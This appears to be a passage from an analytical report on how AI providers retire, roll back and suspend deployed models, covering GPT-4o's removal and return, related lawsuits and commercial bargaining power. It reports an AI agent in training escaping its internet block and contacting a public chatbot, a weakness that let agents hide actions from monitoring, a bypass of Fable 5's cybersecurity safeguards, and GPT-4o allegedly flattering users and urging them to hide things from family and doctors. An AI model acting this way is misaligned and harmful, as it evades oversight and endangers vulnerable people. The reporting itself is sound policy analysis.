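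The opposing view is that the provider created both the attachment and the fault by the same means. Kirk and colleagues observe that companies usually train models on people's reactions to single conversations, which is when warmth appeals most. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal had this weakness, and according to Wu, the company presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. On this view, users' grief at the correction is partly a result of the fault itself, and a model that fosters attachment also makes users more likely to oppose its removal.

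Kirk and colleagues' experiment supports the second view for the average user, though a month with a general sample can't rule out large benefits for a few isolated people. But how an attachment formed doesn't determine how much losing it hurts. A user who became dependent on a model because it flattered him did nothing wrong, and the pain a sudden change causes him matters. Still, he can't reasonably claim that his attachment justifies keeping the flattery, since others may suffer from the decisions it encourages.

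His loss is best treated like an operator's migration cost, which a provider can reduce with notice, a chance to say goodbye and a way to take old conversations elsewhere. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) similarly argues that ending such a relationship is often essential but becomes traumatic when a company cuts it off without support. It calls the ban on minors at Character.AI, a companion service, much needed, but also counts it among the safety changes that caused harm.

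How much notice a provider should give depends on how much harm the fault does. Suppose the distress from an immediate change would amount to 100 units of harm, and a month's notice would halve it. If the fault does 1 unit of harm a day, a month's notice prevents 50 units and allows 30, so it is worth giving. If the fault does 5 units a day, a month's notice allows 150, so the provider should make the change at once and put its effort into helping the people who are upset.

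## GPT-4o: removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice in August 2025, then reversed the decision within the month. It removed the model again in February 2026, after giving users 15 days' notice, and this time kept to its decision. Protest clearly changed what the company did the first time, but it is harder to say whether users extracted a concession, gave OpenAI useful information about demand, or objected fairly to a clumsy change.

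### From default model to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default model. By Wu's count, it remained the default for 451 days, longer than any model except ChatGPT's first. People had well over a year to build habits around it, though OpenAI changed the model more than once under the same name, most notoriously in April 2025, when an update made it more flattering to users.

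On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o. According to Wu, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly gave way, writing on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, dates his promise to keep the model for paying customers to "days after" the launch, and Wu dates the model's return to August too. Accounts of how quickly OpenAI responded can differ because some use the date of the promise and others the date of the model's return. Altman added that OpenAI would watch how many people used GPT-4o when deciding how long to keep it. Free users did not get it back (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

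OpenAI soon restricted the restored model. On 2 September it announced a router that could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before it answers, whichever model the user had picked. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a conversation on an emotional topic. A subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth could therefore lose it while upset. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o but could still withhold it from the conversations where its faults could do the most damage.

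On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and two versions of GPT-5. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's style. It also said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendly tone and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o because these improvements were in place and most usage was on GPT-5.2.

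According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular purpose. This gave them 64 days' notice, compared with 15 for individual subscribers.

After GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February, developers could still use the fixed snapshot gpt-4o-2024-11-20 through the API, and OpenAI did not schedule that snapshot's shutdown until much later. On 17 February, developers did lose chatgpt-4o-latest, the name under which OpenAI offered them the version in use in ChatGPT.

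Many campaigners took little comfort in that snapshot because OpenAI had kept changing the model in ChatGPT after November 2024. In March 2025 the company said it planned to bring its latest improvements to a dated snapshot, but Wu found none. Shortly before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users were building their own GPT-4o chatbots through the API. After 17 February they could do this only with an older version than the one they had used in ChatGPT.

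### What the 0.1% figure measures

OpenAI defended its decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez converts this to about 100,000 people, using an estimate of 100 million daily users, which may be low. The Los Angeles Times (2025) put ChatGPT's weekly audience at 700 million in August 2025. If a third of them had used it on a given day, 0.1% would be about 233,000 people.

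The percentage is also small partly because it counts free users, who could not select GPT-4o. If, hypothetically, one daily user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. The daily count also leaves out people who used the model twice a week but not on that day. By January, the people who had cared most in August had also had six months to stop using ChatGPT.

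Even 2% of paying users is a small minority, and OpenAI was probably right that most usage had moved to other models. But usage share measures how many people would lose something, not how much each would lose, and a retirement that affects one user in a thousand can still be a serious loss for that user.

### Lawsuits over harm

While campaigners were asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, other people were suing over harm they believed it had caused. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August, less than three weeks after GPT-5's launch. Fortune (2025) reports that they blame GPT-4o's human-like manner and tendency to flatter, and allege that it gave their son instructions for suicide and advised him to hide an earlier attempt from them. They also allege that OpenAI rushed the model's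 release. Their demands include age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. The company said in a November 2025 court filing that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back years (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

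Lawyers filed seven more suits on 6 November 2025. In their petition to have all eight heard together, they said every case concerned GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. Five of the eight involve deaths, and two of the dead were minors. The plaintiffs in the other three say ChatGPT caused them delusions or other psychological injury. The lawyers blame the model's memory for intimate details, its imitation of empathy, its flattery and its availability at any hour. Keep4o campaigners most wanted to preserve several of these qualities.

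Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026, ten days before GPT-4o's retirement. The order (Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco, *Order Re*, 2026) brought together 12 cases, including four that arrived after the petition, and paused them until a trial judge took over. Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases share the claim that the model is a defective product.

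One of the 12 cases concerns someone who was not the user. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions, and his estate has sued separately in federal court. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled in April 2026 that the federal case could continue alongside the state one. He did not decide whether the allegations were true. If they are, Adams was an outsider whose interests a bargain between a provider and its subscribers would leave out.

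In May 2026 the parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, also sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had acted as a "drug coach" (Daily Journal, *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*, 2026). Florida sued the company in June, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. The states also cite some models' flattery of users as evidence that the company cultivated dependence, but their complaints cover much more than GPT-4o.

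The case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, bears most directly on the model's return. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. They allege that in January GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her seizure medication over about 25 days, that no doctor had approved the schedule, and that the model at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. The New York Times reviewed her chats and found at least 158 expressions of concern about the plan, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. She died on or about 12 February, the day before OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT.

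Raine died before OpenAI removed GPT-4o, so the decision to bring it back cannot have contributed to his death. Wan's conversations took place after OpenAI had restored the model under pressure from users. If her parents' account is right, GPT-4o contributed to her death, but it does not follow that she would have lived if OpenAI had refused to restore it in August, since another model might have given her the same advice. It is also unclear whether the router introduced in September treated any of her conversations as sensitive.

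OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued. The discontinuation matters for future users but does not answer a claim about what happened earlier. Her parents argue that OpenAI could have corrected the fault without retiring the model. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models include a hard rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while the guidance on medical advice carries less authority.

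No court had ruled on the Wan allegations when City News Service reported them. In May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) listed several basic questions in the coordinated cases as unsettled, including whether a chatbot counts as a product. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service. If the courts agreed, product liability law would not apply to it.

### Whether users held OpenAI up

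Paying users won another 190 days with GPT-4o, counting from its first removal. They also got warmer successors and more control over tone, but they did not win permanent access or any concessions for free users. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the warmer successors, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 26 days after GPT-4o.

If this was hold-up, subscribers who would have stayed anyway used the threat of leaving, and the embarrassment of a public backlash, to get better terms. OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers, who could threaten to cancel, and this is consistent with hold-up. But running an old model takes computing power, so a company that was only meeting demand might also have kept it for paying users.

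The February retirement is harder to explain as hold-up. Users protested again, and a host told Altman during a live podcast that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat, but OpenAI went ahead. One explanation is that the company now knew how little revenue it stood to lose. If 100,000 subscribers paying an assumed $20 a month all left, it would lose $24 million a year. In August it could only guess how many people really used the model. Bringing it back gave OpenAI six months to count them, whether or not that was the intention.

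OpenAI describes the episode as a response to ordinary customer feedback. It says it misjudged what people wanted, brought GPT-4o back, built what they liked into the next versions and withdrew GPT-4o when few still chose it. This account explains most of the sequence without any threats, but a company that had yielded to pressure would probably describe it the same way. The account also leaves out safety, which matters because the warmth subscribers asked for was closely tied to the emotional reliance that OpenAI said it had reduced in GPT-5.

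Many users complained more simply that OpenAI had managed the change badly. They had paid for a service and lost part of it on the day they learned of the change, with no time to try both models. OpenAI later conceded that some of them had needed more time. It did not help that in November 2025 an OpenAI employee posted, and later deleted, a message hoping that GPT-4o would die soon. OpenAI's second notice gave users 15 days, still far less than the six months it promises developers for generally available models.

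Bad management is a reason to delay a model's retirement, but not to keep the model permanently. The software company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first migration, and a writer moving a creative routine to another model should rarely need 190 days. Some of the extra time was therefore more than the practical work of moving required, although grieving users may have needed longer than the migration itself took, and OpenAI was still improving the replacements.

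The best explanation for the August reversal is that users had a fair complaint about notice and OpenAI made a commercial judgement about demand. Hold-up may have played a part, but the public record can be explained without it.

OpenAI's subscription records would be better evidence. They would show how many heavy users of GPT-4o cancelled between the removal and the return, and how many left after February, when the company did not reverse its decision. If most of those who had threatened to leave kept paying, their threats were less serious than they seemed, and hold-up becomes more plausible. If they left in large numbers, they had meant what they said. The test is imperfect, because someone who meant the threat in August could have stayed in February after finding GPT-5.2 warm enough.

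Internal messages from August 2025 would help explain why OpenAI restored GPT-4o. They might show that executives worried about cancellations from people whose complaints they thought baseless, that they admitted they should have given notice, or that someone weighed the risk of returning the model to vulnerable users. Some of this may come out in court. The lawyers who petitioned to coordinate the cases expect to collect terabytes of records and question at least 20 company personnel.

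### GPT-5.6 and the "two generations back" rule

OpenAI handled a later retirement differently. In late November 2026 it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would leave ChatGPT on 23 December, about 30 days later, and that GPT-6.2 Sol would be the new default. According to ASCII.jp, OpenAI also said that as it releases new models it will, in principle, retire those from two generations back, to free computing power and give more people access to stronger models.

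The complaints about GPT-5.6's retirement resembled those about GPT-4o's. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported that fans considered the replacement inferior. Others said they would cancel, or compared the loss to losing a friend. Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026) counted hundreds of posts asking OpenAI to keep the model. Some came from people who found that GPT-6 summarised too much and lost nuance, or who trusted GPT-5.6 more for cybersecurity work. When Infobae published its report on 26 November, the retirement date was still 23 December.

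OpenAI's record fits the rule reasonably well if each numbered release counts as a generation. The most recent example is GPT-5.5, whose retirement Jin (2026) reported 27 days ahead in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*.

| Model | Date of removal from ChatGPT | Newer release at the time | Releases behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 1 |
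| GPT-5 | 13 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, final removal | 13 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 11 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 October 2026 | GPT-6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | GPT-6.2 | 2 |

The clear exception is GPT-4o's removal, which OpenAI had to reverse. Under the later rule, GPT-4o would have stayed in ChatGPT until GPT-5.1 arrived, and users could have compared it with GPT-5 in the meantime. The rule also gives people who adopt GPT-6.2 some idea of how long they will have it, but no date, because that depends on how fast OpenAI releases new models. GPT-5.6's users learned of the rule and the model's retirement at the same time, after they had already formed habits.

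A calmer response to GPT-5.6 would not by itself show that better notice had worked. Users may be less attached to a model that was not the default for as long as 451 days, or they may have concluded from the events of February that protest no longer changes OpenAI's decisions.

Some Reddit users proposed that OpenAI keep GPT-5.6 on a separate menu, with usage limits or an extra charge. They were offering to cover the computing cost that OpenAI gave as its reason for retiring the model, rather than making a threat. Such an offer deserves serious consideration if a model's only drawback is its running cost, but not if the model has a dangerous fault.

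## Rolling back, restricting or suspending a model in use

OpenAI gave weeks of notice before retiring GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 because it treated neither retirement as an emergency. Providers have much less time when a fault is dangerous, and in several such cases from 2025 and 2026 they acted within days or even hours. If dependence on deployed models were a strong barrier to correction, we would expect providers to have hesitated in these cases too.

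### A plan made before the fault appears

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) made an early case for planning these responses in advance. They considered cases where testing before release had failed to prevent danger, whether the model was already dangerous when released or became so later. They divided the response into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery, following the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents.

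O'Brien and colleagues, who had catastrophic risks in mind, describe tools that range from narrow to drastic. A provider can block certain users, limit how often people may query the model, remove some of its functions, forbid particular uses or shut it down. Most of these tools would also work against lesser faults.

They also recommend that developers establish with downstream users, before any incident, that such corrections are allowed. In hold-up theory terms, this settles the right to interrupt the service while customers can still choose another supplier. It doesn't reduce the losses an interruption causes them. A hospital that has agreed to a possible shutdown, for example, still needs a substitute when the shutdown comes.

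The table compares four cases. The last is not a correction in the strict sense, because OpenAI stopped the model before its public release.

| Case | Fault | Time to act | Who lost service | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery and encouragement of rash acts | New instructions the same day, full rollback about two days later | Nobody | The previous version |
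| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A way round its cybersecurity safeguards | Under five hours from a government order | All customers, for 18 to 19 days | The same model with a stricter filter |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | An agent in training reached the internet | 2.5 hours from alert to stopping the run, five days to a wider pause | Apparently only OpenAI's own staff | Training and internal use, with tighter controls |
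| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Not known | Nobody | Not applicable |

### The April 2025 rollback

OpenAI could replace the flattering GPT-4o update with the version every user had been using the week before. But the update also contained changes meant to improve the model's use of memory and give it fresher data, and a full rollback removed those along with the flattery.

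OpenAI needed the rollback because its checks before launch had missed the model's sycophancy. It had discussed this risk for some time but ran no test for it before deployment, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. It found the problem by monitoring early use and feedback for two days after the release. It has since promised to treat problems with personality and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates.

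Rolling back a model also restores any faults in the earlier version. OpenAI described the earlier GPT-4o as more balanced, but Adam Raine's parents blame the model's flattery for their son's death on 11 April, two weeks before the faulty update. If their allegations are right, OpenAI quickly removed a sudden increase in flattery but left a harmful amount in place.

### Why Anthropic suspended Fable 5

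Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking certain users is among the narrowest tools in O'Brien and colleagues' plan, but Anthropic had not built a reliable way to do it by nationality.

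The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), a software developer, was running a script that queried the model about once a minute, and the script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Either the company took longer, or the 90 minutes began some time after the order arrived.

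The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. By Anthropic's account, the bypass gave attackers nothing new, and such a narrow finding should not have led to the recall of a commercial model.

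Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and most of the published evidence for it comes from the company's own tests. The company says government researchers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong, but they were judging the safeguards as a whole. The government may also have had other worries. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* relays reports that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and that officials feared foreign rivals could study or copy the model. If those reports are right, showing that other models can find the same bugs would not have addressed the government's concern.

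One difficulty was that nobody had agreed how bad a bypass must be to justify a shutdown. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues had called for a common industry approach. After the suspension, Anthropic proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the standard. Such a scale could make a government's demand easier to judge, though all four companies sell AI models or access to them and would benefit from a high threshold.

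### What Fable 5's customers lost

Requests to Fable 5 failed with an error message that included instructions to use Opus 4.8, which stayed available. Switching was a small change for a person choosing a model from a menu, but it could be a larger one for a business. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check whether their validation procedures, promises to customers or industry rules required a review before they switched. It also warned that software that automatically adopts the newest model might have been using Fable 5 without anyone choosing it.

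Some business leaders described severe disruption. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, told NDTV that Indian teams had lost access overnight "with no warning and no recourse". Neehar Pathare of 63SATS Cybertech claimed in Business Standard's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* that companies had to go back to older testing tools and manual code review, so fixing vulnerabilities would take weeks instead of hours.

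These claims should be discounted somewhat, because both men sell security services and Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Pathare himself said that banks were still designing their testing systems around the new models. The suspension probably disrupted more plans than working systems, as one would expect if dependence takes time to build.

Anthropic restored access through its own services on 1 July and said the cloud platforms would follow as soon as possible. Mythos 5 became available again to a set of US organisations, while other partners were still waiting. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless coding requests more often.

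The filter therefore caused lasting problems for people who had nothing to do with the bypass. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, a benchmarking group, saw Fable 5's debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9 and blamed the switch to Opus 4.8. Nobody has verified those scores, and Opus 4.8 would have to be very poor at debugging to explain that drop. BridgeMind may have counted some blocked requests as failures.

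Before these events, Anthropic already required Fable 5 users to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate bypasses of the safeguards. It acknowledged that this policy hurt its relations with customers. The monitoring that makes quick correction possible can also put people off a product.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that a provider can withdraw a widely available model in an evening. It is little evidence of whether a provider would choose to, because Anthropic acted under a legal order that it opposed.

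### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI itself chose to pause training of its top models after an incident on 20 September. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software tools, was doing a search exercise in training that should have had no access to the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the agent found a gap in the filtering of web addresses and reached a public chatbot. It then sent the chatbot 18 requests for help, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The automatic shutdown failed to trigger, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after an alert.

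OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. The evidence suggests that the pause did not affect customers who use those models to search the web or write code, although the wording could have covered them. When OpenAI announced the end of the pause, it said it had resumed training and "internal inference", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Customers would also have noticed losing such functions for days, and no press account of the pause mentions an outage.

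The pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. The company says the pause lasted 11 days, counting from when it stopped the first run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision on the broader pause to Friday 25 September, so that pause lasted about six days.

OpenAI set the conditions for ending the pause and decided itself when it had met them. It used teams of agents to attack its own systems, repaired the weaknesses they found and barred internet access during training. It also said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let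 agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The pause is weak evidence about lock-in. It delayed OpenAI's own research, but no operator had to rewrite a prompt and no user lost an AI companion.

Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. OpenAI gave up or postponed the income and may have lost ground to rivals. But no customers were using the model, so OpenAI had nobody to warn, no notice period to observe and no old version to keep running while customers switched. If the same fault had come to light a year after release, OpenAI would have faced all of those problems as well as the lost income.

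### Copies the provider does not control

These decisions all depended on the provider's control of the computers that ran the model. A developer loses that control when it publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer can publish a corrected version and stop distributing the old one, but people who already have copies can keep using them, and companies that host the old version for others can keep serving it. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their framework for this reason.

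In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed an open model that OpenAI had planned to release the following week. According to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek account of a TechCrunch story, he wanted more safety tests because nobody can take weights back once they are released.

A developer in this position has to look for future faults before release. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI imitated an attacker by training the model further to make it dangerous. Its safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" capability level for biological, chemical or cyber risks. The test is a sensible precaution, but attackers' methods may improve after release, and OpenAI cannot recall the model if they do.

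Open weights reduce the risk of hold-up by the provider. An operator with its own copy can keep using a model even if the provider withdraws it or tries to force a move to a more expensive one. The Keep4o campaigners would have had little reason to oppose GPT-4o's withdrawal if they could have downloaded it. But an operator with its own copy can also ignore a correction that protects other people.

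Closed models can have a milder version of this problem. National Law Review advised companies to check whether other platforms were still routing requests to Fable 5 after Anthropic suspended it. Anthropic could at least require those platforms to stop.

### What made these corrections easy

The cases are consistent with the idea that providers can correct a model quickly when the faulty version is new, the fault is serious, a substitute is ready and the provider hosts the model itself, but we can't tell from them how much each condition matters. Both faulty versions in public use were only days old. A version that new nearly always has a predecessor that customers were using the week before, so a new version and a ready substitute tend to occur together.

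Severity is harder to assess. Fable 5's customers had the longest outage, over a fault that Anthropic considered minor, because the government disagreed and had the power to decide. Every quick withdrawal required central hosting, but central hosting only gives a provider the means to act. OpenAI also hosted GPT-4o centrally when it removed the model in August 2025 and then brought it back.

The sample is also biased toward cases where someone acted, because a provider that finds a fault and leaves it alone has little reason to disclose that decision. A fair test would need internal records of the faults providers found in older models, including those they chose not to fix.

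The closest available case is the router that moved some sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o. The model was almost sixteen months old, and OpenAI had just restored it after protests. The company nevertheless announced the router on 2 September 2025, a week after Raine's parents sued, and began using it later that month. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit was the reason, but the case suggests that a provider can restrict an old and popular model even when withdrawing it has proved too difficult.

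## Who gains bargaining power: providers, operators, cloud hosts and governments

A provider that hosts its own model can restrict it overnight, but doing so may cost it customers, suppliers or government work. Apart from the provider, three kinds of party are big enough to bargain over this on their own: large operators, the cloud companies that host models, and governments. (Individual users have to protest together, as they did over GPT-4o.)

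| Party | What it has sunk | What it can threaten | How credible the threat is | Effect on correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training costs and long contracts for computing power | To cut off access or withhold new models | Strong against an operator with one supplier, weak against one with several | Can force a correction through, or leave a fault alone to protect sales |
| Large operator | Prompts, tests and software built on the model | To move its spending to a rival | Stronger if it already uses several models and the provider has capacity to spare | Usually delays it, unless the fault hurts the operator's own business |
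| Cloud host | Data centres, and often shares in the provider | To favour its own models | Stronger for small disadvantages than for a complete break, which would hurt the host too | Can delay a retirement by keeping its own dates |
| Government | Its own systems built on the model | To stop buying, bar contractors or order a suspension | Strong, since the US government has tried all three | Pushes either way, depending on whether it needs the model or fears it |

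Most public disputes between these parties concerned access or terms of use rather than faulty models. They still show how much leverage each party has, which that party could also use to speed up or delay a correction.

### OpenAI, Cursor and Windsurf

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several companies. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* said the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI broke those terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*,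 xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models.

OpenAI's agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for. It also said it would not supply future models in the meantime, because it felt more accountable for the use of its upcoming, more capable model, Astra.

The threat would have done Cursor little damage. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%. If revenue followed traffic, that would be about $200 million of the roughly $4 billion a year Cursor was taking in. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, or reached them through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Anthropic also promised more computing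 power for Claude in Cursor. Truell had reason to play down the loss, but with this many alternatives, Cursor had little quasi-rent for OpenAI to bargain over.

OpenAI did not carry out the threat. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections on how others may use its models and their outputs. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, neither company disclosed the financial terms.

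OpenAI may have used its power over access to win a real safeguard, or it may have dropped a threat that would have cost it sales and accepted weak protections to save face. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays speculation from TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. The wording of the protections would help show which account is right, but the companies have published almost nothing about it.

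Anthropic had used similar power a year earlier. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025 amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch. Windsurf's risk of losing access therefore depended partly on who might buy it, which few operators would think to consider when choosing a model.

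Anthropic restricted Windsurf when a rival might buy it, yet offered Cursor more capacity after a rival, SpaceX, had bought it. One difference is that Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month, which SpaceX could have withdrawn in retaliation. But Cursor was also a large customer, and OpenAI's departure would have let Anthropic sell more, so commercial interest could easily explain Anthropic's choice without any fear of SpaceX.

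### How much a large customer's threat is worth

The best figures on large customers come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its public share sale. In 2025 its two biggest customers each provided 12% of its revenue. From January to September 2026 no customer provided more than 10%, and the top five together provided about 25%, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Anthropic's revenue for those nine months was about $33 billion, the sum of the first-half figure in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and the third-quarter figure in the same outlet's *Anthropic IPO*. The top five customers therefore spent an average of about $1.7 billion each.

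Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Anthropic's own costs are much harder to cut. By 30 September it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

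The provider is less exposed than the owner of the printing press, because computing power is not specific to one customer. If a customer paying $1.7 billion left, Anthropic could sell the capacity to somebody else or train models on it, and would lose only what it failed to recover that way. Its revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and it held about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, so losing one such customer would be a manageable setback. The threat to leave would be more serious if demand were falling or if several large customers left together.

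It is harder to establish whether a customer would leave. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the spending-management company Ramp showing that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers in April. The lead can change, but a firm that starts paying Anthropic may well keep paying OpenAI too.

On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models processed 13% of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers seem to have moved a lot of cheap, high-volume work to open models while continuing to pay for Claude where they thought it was worth the price. Vercel's customers can switch models more easily than most, because they already use software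 that connects them to many models.

Growth, rather than rapid upgrading, could explain most of Anthropic's statement that over 80% of its latest quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. If every first-quarter customer had kept spending the same amount on the same old model, and only the additional spending had gone to new models, those new models would still have earned 72% of third-quarter revenue. Some customers must have upgraded to bring the share above 80%, but the figure is consistent with Kim's finding that most public projects migrate late.

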